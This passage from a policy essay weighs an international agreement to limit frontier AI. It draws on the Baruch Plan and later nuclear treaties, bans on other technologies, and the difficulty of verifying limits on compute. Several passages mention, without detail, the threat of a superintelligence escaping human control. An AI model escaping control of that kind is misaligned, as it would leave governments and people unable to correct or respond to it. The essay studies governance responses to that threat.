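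The losses may be smaller than this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note that new medicines must go through clinical trials, which take years. Faster discovery alone would therefore save fewer lives than it might seem, at least until governments reform the trials. Semafor argues that existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies kept building data centres. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project are "not exactly de-growthers". Thomas Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

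Too little caution could also delay AI's benefits. Egan and colleagues warn that a serious AI accident could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. They prefer better monitoring and preparation to heavy regulation, but recommend working with adversaries on how to respond to AI incidents.

### Keeping options open

A government that does not know how dangerous AI is, or whether China would cooperate, may not want to commit itself to any plan. A 2026 paper from RAND, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, recommends "Freedom of Action" for this reason. According to Clark, its purpose is to let the United States secure its advantage while making sure that humanity survives and keeps control of its own future. RAND compares seven possible strategies, from American dominance or unrestricted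 development to joint development with China and a verified global halt. The best choice depends on five unknowns:

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is serious danger from AI close? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development looks better |
| Can humans and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy advanced AI | Restrain it, or protect people from it |
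| Can states cooperate on restraint? | Negotiated limits become possible | Only coercion can impose limits |
| Can one country gain a decisive advantage? | Acting alone may make sense if the US can keep its lead | No country can dictate terms |
| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Others can press ahead whatever the US does |

In the meantime, RAND wants the government to invest in safety research, better information about AI at home and abroad, emergency plans, and technology for verifying possible agreements. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy of riding out the transition has a similar aim. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) adds that competing states need a stable security architecture if people are to keep meaningful agency as AI advances. This is an objection to committing to a deal now, but much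 of the same preparation would help in making one later.

The main difficulty is that some options disappear if nobody acts. *Radical Optionality* argues that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI will take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists to start. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the United States is in practice following RAND's acceleration strategy, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seat belts, headlights or brakes. A government can postpone a treaty and keep its options open if it builds inspection systems in the meantime, but if it postpones those too, it has in effect chosen to race.

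### China's doubts

Because Beijing has never had to respond to an American offer of mutual limits, its likely objections are mostly inferences by outsiders.

The most obvious objection is that a freeze would keep China in second place. Yishan, a commentator cited by Mowshowitz, thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would refuse a deal that made American superiority permanent. Friedman says Beijing would see such a deal as containment enforced by technology. Plan A avoids this by giving Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, but these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. Mowshowitz fears there may be no terms both governments would sign, though he notes that other deals looked impossible until the need became great enough.

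China may also see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists many industries in which China leads, including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and questions whether a confident, rising power would accept very invasive inspections only because it is eight months behind in one technology. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would weaken China's reason to sign, but replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

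Inspections would worry Beijing even if the limits were fair. Foreign officials inside Chinese data centres could learn how good the country's chips are, how its companies train models and which sites matter to the armed forces. That information would help American companies compete or American generals choose targets. Under Plan A, the chips would eventually contain software that let either government stop them remotely. Chinese leaders would have to trust that Washington would not use this power in a trade dispute or a crisis over Taiwan. American leaders would worry that China might shut down both countries' AI if its economy depended on AI less than America's did.

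The best reply to fears of espionage is that governments could negotiate checks that confirm the size and purpose of a training run without revealing the model or the methods behind it. Such checks would reduce the risk, but they would not settle who stays ahead in AI.

### Objections to any agreement and objections to one design

Negotiators could meet several of these objections by changing the terms. They could protect users' conversations better, permit some open-weight models, leave out the remote off-switch, or set limits that let China catch up. Each change has a drawback, usually less safety or less American support, but none rules out a deal. The surveillance objection, for example, is very strong against Plan A but barely applies to a hotline or an exchange of safety research.

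Other objections apply to any serious limit on frontier AI, so better drafting cannot resolve them. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible or very distant has no reason to accept the losses from such a limit, however well the treaty protects privacy. Someone who thinks the United States can safely win a decisive advantage will reject any deal that prevents it. New evidence about AI could change these people's minds.

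Many critics still support modest cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor list more international cooperation among the policies that would help however AI develops, and RAND wants ways to verify agreements that nobody has negotiated yet. The hardest conflict is over which country leads. If Washington insists on staying ahead and Beijing insists on equality, no inspection system can satisfy both. To reach an agreement, one of them would have to decide that the danger matters more than its position.

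## What does nuclear arms control teach?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up under international control. The offer failed, and by 1949 the Soviet Union had a bomb too. The two countries eventually limited their nuclear weapons, but only after each could destroy the other. Supporters of an agreement on AI cite the failed offer as a warning about missed chances, and the later treaties as evidence that bitter rivals can make deals.

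### The Baruch Plan

Some scientists wanted negotiations before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling it. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had mainly come to suspect that Bohr was a security risk.

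In December 1945 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to create a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee to prepare an American proposal. Most of the ideas came from a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power agency. The group included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

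The consultants first looked for an adequate system of inspection, but decided that inspection alone could not work. A reactor that generates power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If each country ran its own reactors, inspectors would have to make sure no plutonium went missing, and rivalry would give every country a reason to hide some. Their March 1946 report, available as Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, therefore proposed an international authority that would own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines, plants that made bomb material, and research on explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a "red light", so inspectors would not have to prove what the uranium was for.

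The authority would also do its own research so that its staff could recognise new dangers. It would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would hold them all if the system broke down.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan substantially. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He also insisted that no great power should be able to escape punishment by using its veto in the UN Security Council. He said punishment had to be swift because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months.

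Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a very different proposal:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns and runs them | Private companies can run them under the authority's control | Each state keeps its own |
| American bombs | The US gives them up in stages | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
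| Violations | They serve as a warning to other states | The UN punishes them, with no veto | Each state punishes them under its own laws, and the veto stays |

The two governments disagreed most about what should happen first. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of the world's uranium. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States had given up anything. Washington could then have abandoned the deal and kept the information.

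Much of the public argument was about the veto, which mattered less. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only serious punishment would be war, whatever the voting rules. For the same reason, removing the American and Chinese veto from the draft treaty to halt AI would not make either country much easier to punish.

The plan failed even though the commission's scientific experts had found no reason to think effective control was technically impossible, as Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. At the end of December 1946 the commission approved a report that drew largely on Baruch's proposals, with ten members in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Baruch resigned, and the talks continued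 without result until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

### Was there a real chance before 1949?

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog essay that draws lessons for AI, describes the Soviet test as effectively ending the chance to create a central atomic authority. This reading suggests that the leading country should make a deal while it is still ahead. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that there was ever a real chance. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that there were more than enough causes to produce it.

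Stalin was one cause of the Baruch Plan's failure. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to show how closely he followed the talks. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its nuclear monopoly. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

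American support was weak too. Many officials thought the country needed the bomb to deter the much larger Soviet army, and many expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked enough good uranium. Two of the government's leading science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was about right. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda.

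More sincere negotiators would still have faced another problem. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown American planners where to bomb. The Soviet Union had reason to worry, since several American generals favoured a preventive attack. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or rough equality between the two countries in nuclear and conventional forces. They warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. An earlier approach like the one Bohr suggested might have gone better, but nobody can test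 that.

The history therefore only weakly supports the idea that a country should hurry to make a deal while it leads. The American lead was itself an obstacle, because it made Washington less willing to compromise and Moscow determined to catch up. The failure to reach a deal still had very serious consequences, as the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

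### The agreements that came later

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology with countries that promised not to use it for weapons. This led in 1957 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but does not own them. The most ambitious plan, from 1946, had relied on two technical assumptions that failed within about a decade. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory, explains that uranium turned out to be more common than people had thought, so it was no longer practical to control every mine. The planners had also wrongly believed that they could treat nuclear fuel to make it useless for bombs.

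Sharing nuclear technology had its own dangers. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

The superpowers made their first important agreements with each other after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when they came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. The agreement required no inspections and did not limit either side's weapons.

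In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union joined Britain in banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. The treaty allowed underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. Earlier that year the United States had wanted seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union had offered at most three. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but both sides kept testing underground and building more weapons.

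The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Other members accept IAEA inspections and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate towards disarmament. Benjamin Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in keeping the weapons from other countries (cited in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 studies).

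In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to the treaty. Many countries also held back because an ally with nuclear weapons promised to defend them, or because bombs were expensive and difficult to build. But a total so far below Kennedy's figures is good evidence that the spread of a dangerous technology isn't inevitable.

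Limits on the superpowers' own missiles came later still. The United States had a huge lead in the early 1960s, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles. In 1972 the two countries signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which froze the number of missile launchers and restricted defences against missiles. They limited defences because a well-defended country might think it could attack first and survive, which would push its rival to build more missiles. Each side could count the other's launchers by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

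The SALT agreements did not reduce existing arsenals, but *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, argues that they prepared the way for later treaties that did. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted American inspectors at its missile sites, which Stalin would never have done. The world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. Most of the reduction came around and after the end of the Cold War, so better political relations probably mattered at least as much as the earlier treaties.

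### Nuclear arms control in 2026

Many of these limits have now disappeared. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. President Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000.

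Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated a 1985 statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. But Xi left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate, which may signal flexibility.

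IANS's *Trump says China agreed to nuclear-risk talks* (2026) reports that Trump gave no date for the talks. He predicted that China could match the American arsenal within ten years, but said he would find it hard to agree to cut the American arsenal in half. Before the summit, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), by experts at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, said that a commitment to talks, with clear instructions to begin them, would be a significant result. The leaders have now committed to talks, but it is unclear whether they have given instructions to begin them.

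Earlier arms control talks broke down over disputes about other issues. China met with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023, then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The United States ended its strategic talks with Russia after Russia invaded Ukraine. The US-China dialogue on AI could easily end for similar reasons.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

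| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Helps, for now |
| Detection | Tests and large plants leave physical traces | Data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not | Helps only partly |
| Ownership | Governments ran the early programmes | Mostly private companies | Hurts |
| Civilian value | Small in 1946 | Already large | Hurts |
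| Copying | Each bomb needs its own material | Anyone with the weights can copy them cheaply | Hurts |
| Danger to the owner | Mainly accidents and retaliation | The owner may also lose control | Hurts, but gives states another reason to agree |

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion, is the closest nuclear equivalent to AI chips, because nobody can build a bomb without it. Both also have peaceful uses. Most steps in making reactor fuel are also steps towards making a bomb, and the same chips can train a medical model or a dangerous one. Chips may be easier to control at the source, because very few companies can make the best ones, whereas many countries have uranium deposits.

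Chips are harder to control in other ways. The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb changes little over time, so nuclear inspectors can use the same threshold for decades. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. AI inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold as algorithms improved. Chips also give off no radiation that could reveal a hidden store. But hidden chips soon fall behind new ones, while plutonium stays usable for decades.

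The comparison also holds only partly for detection. A nuclear test shakes the ground, and a test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive particles that aircraft can collect. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but better algorithms leave no such trace. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, if states focus on chips and develop the methods early.

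Private ownership of AI makes it harder for governments to keep their promises. In 1946 the American government controlled its own bomb programme and could have shut it down. To do the same with AI today, it would have to force companies to give up products and profits. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) adds that bodies such as the UN are often poorly suited to working directly with companies, and many oppose it. This obstacle is serious but not decisive, since governments already license and closely regulate private nuclear power plants.

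The economic difference may be harder to overcome. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the commercial value of nuclear technology was still unclear in the 1940s, while AI is already used around the world. Truman could have handed over every American reactor without closing any ordinary businesses. A government that restricted AI now would face objections from companies and users who depend on it.

Nuclear non-proliferation is a limited precedent for AI because AI models can be copied. A spy who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, whereas building a bomb from a stolen design also requires fissile material, which is difficult to make.

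The risk of losing control of a superintelligence gives the leading state a reason for restraint that the United States lacked in 1946, if its leaders believe the danger is real. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, but the case that states could lose control of AI still rests partly on theory and can sound like science fiction.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in how much each further advance is worth. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, a thousand more warheads make it little safer. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would similarly stop being useful. Two countries that are equal in AI this year may therefore still have strong reasons to race.

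### Which lessons carry over

The Baruch Plan's most useful lesson for AI is that a serious rival will probably reject terms that keep it permanently behind. The Soviet Union rejected such terms in 1946, and China has long resisted limits on its nuclear arsenal, which is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did accept unequal terms, but they received something in return and were not competing to be the leading power. A similar bargain on AI might satisfy many smaller countries, but probably not China.

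The order of the steps matters too. An agreement on AI that required China to reveal all its data centres before the United States accepted any limits would repeat Baruch's mistake. Both countries could instead declare a few sites at the same time, then accept modest limits, then declare more. Each would learn something about the other at every stage, and neither could leave early with a large advantage.

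The hotline is the easiest precedent to copy, and the incident channel of September 2026 already resembles it. The test ban is a more limited guide. It worked because states banned only the tests they could detect and left the rest for later. Governments could likewise ban only the largest AI training runs, but the research they left unrestricted might matter more than underground nuclear tests did.

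The 26-year delay between the Baruch Plan and the first missile limits is a much worse model. The world survived it partly through deterrence and partly through luck. The superpowers could also wait until both had enough weapons to retaliate. If the main danger from superintelligence is that nobody can control it, waiting until both sides have built it would defeat the purpose of an agreement.

Signore Galilei suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports this, since the IAEA and the missile treaties lasted for decades while the Baruch Plan never took effect. But those measures managed weapons that already existed, and they could tolerate some failures, such as North Korea's bomb. Supporters of a halt think a single uncontrolled superintelligence might end the world, so they would need something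 closer to the complete control that Baruch failed to get. A slowdown that allowed AI to keep improving under supervision would be more like the missile treaties, as long as people could still control the systems it permitted.

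## Which other technologies have states managed to restrict, and why?

States have agreed to limit warships, poison gas, landmines and refrigerants. They have failed to agree on limits for anti-satellite weapons, modern drones and tools for cyberattacks, even when both sides could see the danger of an arms race. Politics explains much of the difference, but the technologies also matter. Compliance is easier to verify for some than for others, and inspecting some of them reveals far more secrets.

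### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so knowing that a technology is dual-use is little help in judging whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe replace this label with two measures.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether the military version needs its own production process, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version to military use. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter by its heavy guns and armour, but the same fermenter can make vaccines or anthrax. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the closer inspectors must get to detect cheating.

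Integration is how deeply a technology is built into the civilian economy and the armed forces. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to spread furthest. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection exposes about a country's military and industry. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks or its car industry, but inspectors at a drone factory might learn the weak points of many military drones, which factories to bomb in a war, and how a commercial rival builds its power systems.

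If a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones but it has few uses overall, states can accept close inspection because it reveals little else. If the technology is widely used but its military uses are easy to distinguish, states can monitor it from a distance. When the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widely used, an agreement needs inspections too intrusive for either side to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

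### What the record shows

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed the technologies that modern states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They found 24 technologies and counted five of them twice because those five had changed so much over time, which made 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both measures and then studied what states had negotiated.

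| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets after 1970. Both led to agreements. | 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with limited inspections or none. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 episodes, such as nuclear and chemical technology. Half led to agreements, some with intrusive inspections. | 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons and modern drones. Only one led to an agreement, on biological weapons. |

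The most persuasive evidence comes from cases where the technology changed but the rival states did not. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from a weapon, and in 1967 the superpowers agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. By the late 1970s satellites had many more uses, and a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, although the same governments signed two missile treaties in those years. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless.

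Long-range rockets, by contrast, became easier to control once missiles sat in silos and no longer shared launch pads with space rockets. A technology's place in the table can therefore improve or worsen with time. In space, technology was not the only obstacle, because in the 1980s the Reagan administration also wanted missile defences in orbit, which a ban could have obstructed.

The evidence has several weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe made the ratings themselves, and had to judge which features mattered most when the features conflicted. The dead zone contains only five episodes. More seriously, they give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same ratings, since both have few military uses, which are hard to distinguish from their many civilian ones. They then place the two in different parts of the table, depending on whether military or commercial worries mattered more in the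 negotiations. The theory helps to explain why the two treaties turned out differently, but no one could have predicted the difference from the ratings alone.

The dataset also leaves out technologies that are not themselves weapons, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. Vaynman and Volpe rate both as widely used and their military uses as hard to distinguish from civilian ones. They exclude these technologies partly because states had little to gain from jointly restricting them, so the absence of a treaty would prove little. This is sensible, but it means the dataset has no direct precedent for an agreement to limit computing power.

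### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or holding biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its drafters left out verification because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. It saw little military value in them and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat.

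That assumption was wrong. Within two years of signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories (Davis, 1999, *Nuclear blindness*). At its height it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 staff, and genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its institute directors, defected in 1989.

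An earlier warning came in 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident 13 years later.

The deception was easy because biological weapons research looks much like medical research. The decision to cheat was political. Davis writes that Soviet leaders did not believe the United States had disarmed and thought the treaty was worthless. An attempt to add inspections to the treaty failed in the early 2000s, partly because biotechnology companies feared for their trade secrets and partly because governments disagreed about export controls and defensive research.

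Governments are still discussing how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention before its review conference in 2027. After their August meeting, they had five days of negotiation left to finish their recommendations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Large-scale biological warfare has remained rare, but *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) suggests that deterrence and the difficulty of using these weapons may explain this as well as the treaties do.

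### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons are also hard to distinguish from civilian products. The nerve agent sarin is a clear, odourless liquid, and so is ethylene glycol, a common industrial compound. Many ordinary chemical plants could quickly switch to making poison. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has one of the most intrusive inspection systems in arms control, and all but four countries have joined it.

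Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference largely to the chemical industry. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature business with few secrets that would help a competitor. Companies were already used to government inspectors at home, and they helped diplomats write rules to protect confidential information. Under those rules, inspectors can visit any site, but the host may lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Political change mattered too. Western governments had insisted on inspections since talks began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted them only in 1987.

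Most armed forces could also manage without poison gas. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington policy institute, notes that gas is useful in battle because it forces the enemy to fight in masks and protective clothing. Most governments have decided that this advantage is not worth the suffering and the risk of retaliation. Restraint can fail when there is no such risk, as it did when Bashar al-Assad used gas against his own people in Syria.

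In this respect, frontier AI companies resemble biotechnology firms more than chemical manufacturers. Their methods change quickly and are among their most valuable secrets, and few of the companies have long experience of government inspection. They would probably resist the kind of access that chemical companies accepted.

### Blinding lasers

In 1995 states banned laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army depended on them. The agreement has no inspections, which governments would have been reluctant to allow because lasers have so many civilian and military uses. CNAS nevertheless judges that the ban has worked remarkably well so far.

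States managed to ban blinding laser weapons partly because the ban forbids so little. Armies may still use lasers to aim weapons, and most "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily, remain legal. Even permanently blinding someone does not violate the ban if it is an accidental result of using a laser for another legitimate purpose. Revulsion at deliberate blinding created political support for the ban, and armies could easily give up blinding lasers because dazzlers could do much the same job. Armies might have resisted a wider ban on laser weapons.

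### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a technology with far greater economic value. These chemicals were used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and they were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments first agreed to cut production of CFCs and later agreed to end it almost completely.

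CFCs were used throughout the economy, but they damaged the ozone layer whatever their purpose. Governments could therefore limit production as a whole, and inspectors did not have to separate harmless uses from harmful ones. A small number of companies made most of the supply, and scientists could detect cheating by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. In 2018, measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

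Substitutes made it much easier for states to agree to restrict CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected to sell replacements. Public alarm at the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 also helped, as did later payments from rich countries to help poorer ones switch and trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty. Frontier AI has no equally good substitute. Specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis could provide some of its benefits, but not the military or commercial advantage of having the most capable general-purpose model.

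### Asilomar

Scientists have sometimes restricted their own research before governments required it. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, in case they created dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules for research it funded.

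Few laboratories could do the experiments, most relied on public money, and the pause lasted only months. The scientists also feared that legislators might otherwise impose harsher rules. But their restraint did not extend to secret weapons work, and Biopreparat later used genetic engineering to make microbes resistant to antibiotics. Most leading AI researchers work for competing companies, so a voluntary pause would be harder to organise today. That is partly why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government for help.

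### Where frontier AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. A military AI system can look the same as a civilian one because the difference is in the software, and inspectors who examined that software might learn about many other weapons and products. They therefore see very poor prospects for controls on military AI.

An agreement on frontier AI could instead limit computing power, which is somewhat easier to observe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of observation. Other countries have a good chance of finding a large training cluster, but they cannot easily tell from outside whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or analysing intelligence.

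To check that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, inspectors might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what program they are running. The answers could reveal commercial and military secrets, including how quickly the country could gather computing power in a crisis. Daley warns that this can become a vicious circle, in which a government that fears spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand even more intrusive checks.

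How hard it is to separate civilian from military AI also depends on the stage of development. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, considers computing power the most promising place to separate the two, although a cluster that models the climate can also run simulations for military planners. Separation becomes harder after training, because a general-purpose model is easy to repurpose. A model that helps doctors make diagnoses could help army medics decide whom to treat first, and a customer-service model could be adapted for intelligence work.

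The theory may be too pessimistic about one kind of agreement. A limit on all large training runs would apply regardless of their purpose, as the limit on CFCs does, so inspectors would not have to separate civilian projects from military ones. CNAS points out that several Cold War arms control treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder.

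Under a general limit, inspectors would still have to tell forbidden training from the permitted running of existing models on the same chips. They would still see secrets, and there will be more of them as AI spreads. Civilian users would also lose the benefits of more capable models, which they would keep under a ban on military uses alone.

### Narrow bans on particular uses

CNAS considers a ban on all military AI about as realistic as a promise in the late nineteenth century not to industrialise. But states of that period did agree to ban some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, and states today might likewise prohibit uses of AI that seem especially dangerous.

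Past agreements suggest that a ban has the best chance when the line between what is allowed and forbidden is clear, few countries are needed to make it work, and the forbidden use has limited military value. Simple prohibitions have generally lasted longer than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, such as the early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and the bombing of cities, which broke down in wartime. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons meets several of these conditions, since it covers only that decision and both governments have good reason to fear a mistake.

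Narrow bans can still be hard to check. A rival cannot see what role AI plays in another country's nuclear command system, and engineers could change the software after inspectors had left. Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest that states focus on behaviour others can observe. For example, states could forbid AI-driven attacks on hospitals and respond if one occurred.

The drawback is that governments would discover a violation only after the harm was done. That may be tolerable for many kinds of cyberattack, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave nobody able to respond. Bans on particular uses are easier to agree on than limits on training, but they do little about this danger, because building the system can be enough to cause it.

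## Can compliance be checked, and will it stay checkable?

Inspectors could start counting chips and visiting data centres now, if governments let them in. But nobody can yet reliably check what a rival's chips are computing, and published estimates of how long it will take to develop that ability range from one or two years to never. Better algorithms and untracked hardware are also weakening some kinds of limits. A low cap on training compute could stop working within a few years, but monitoring large data centres may stay useful for much longer.

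Inspectors would concentrate on hardware because models are hard to judge. Even developers can't directly verify many properties of their own models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Chips are physical objects that can be counted, and TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

| Step | What it can prove | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Does it exist today? |
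|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count chips at the factory | How many new chips enter the market | Chips already sold | Moderate, since auditors see production and sales records | Only as national export checks |
| Locate chips | That declared chips are where their owners say | Undeclared chips | Low if done remotely, higher with visits | Visits are possible now, secure remote checks are not |
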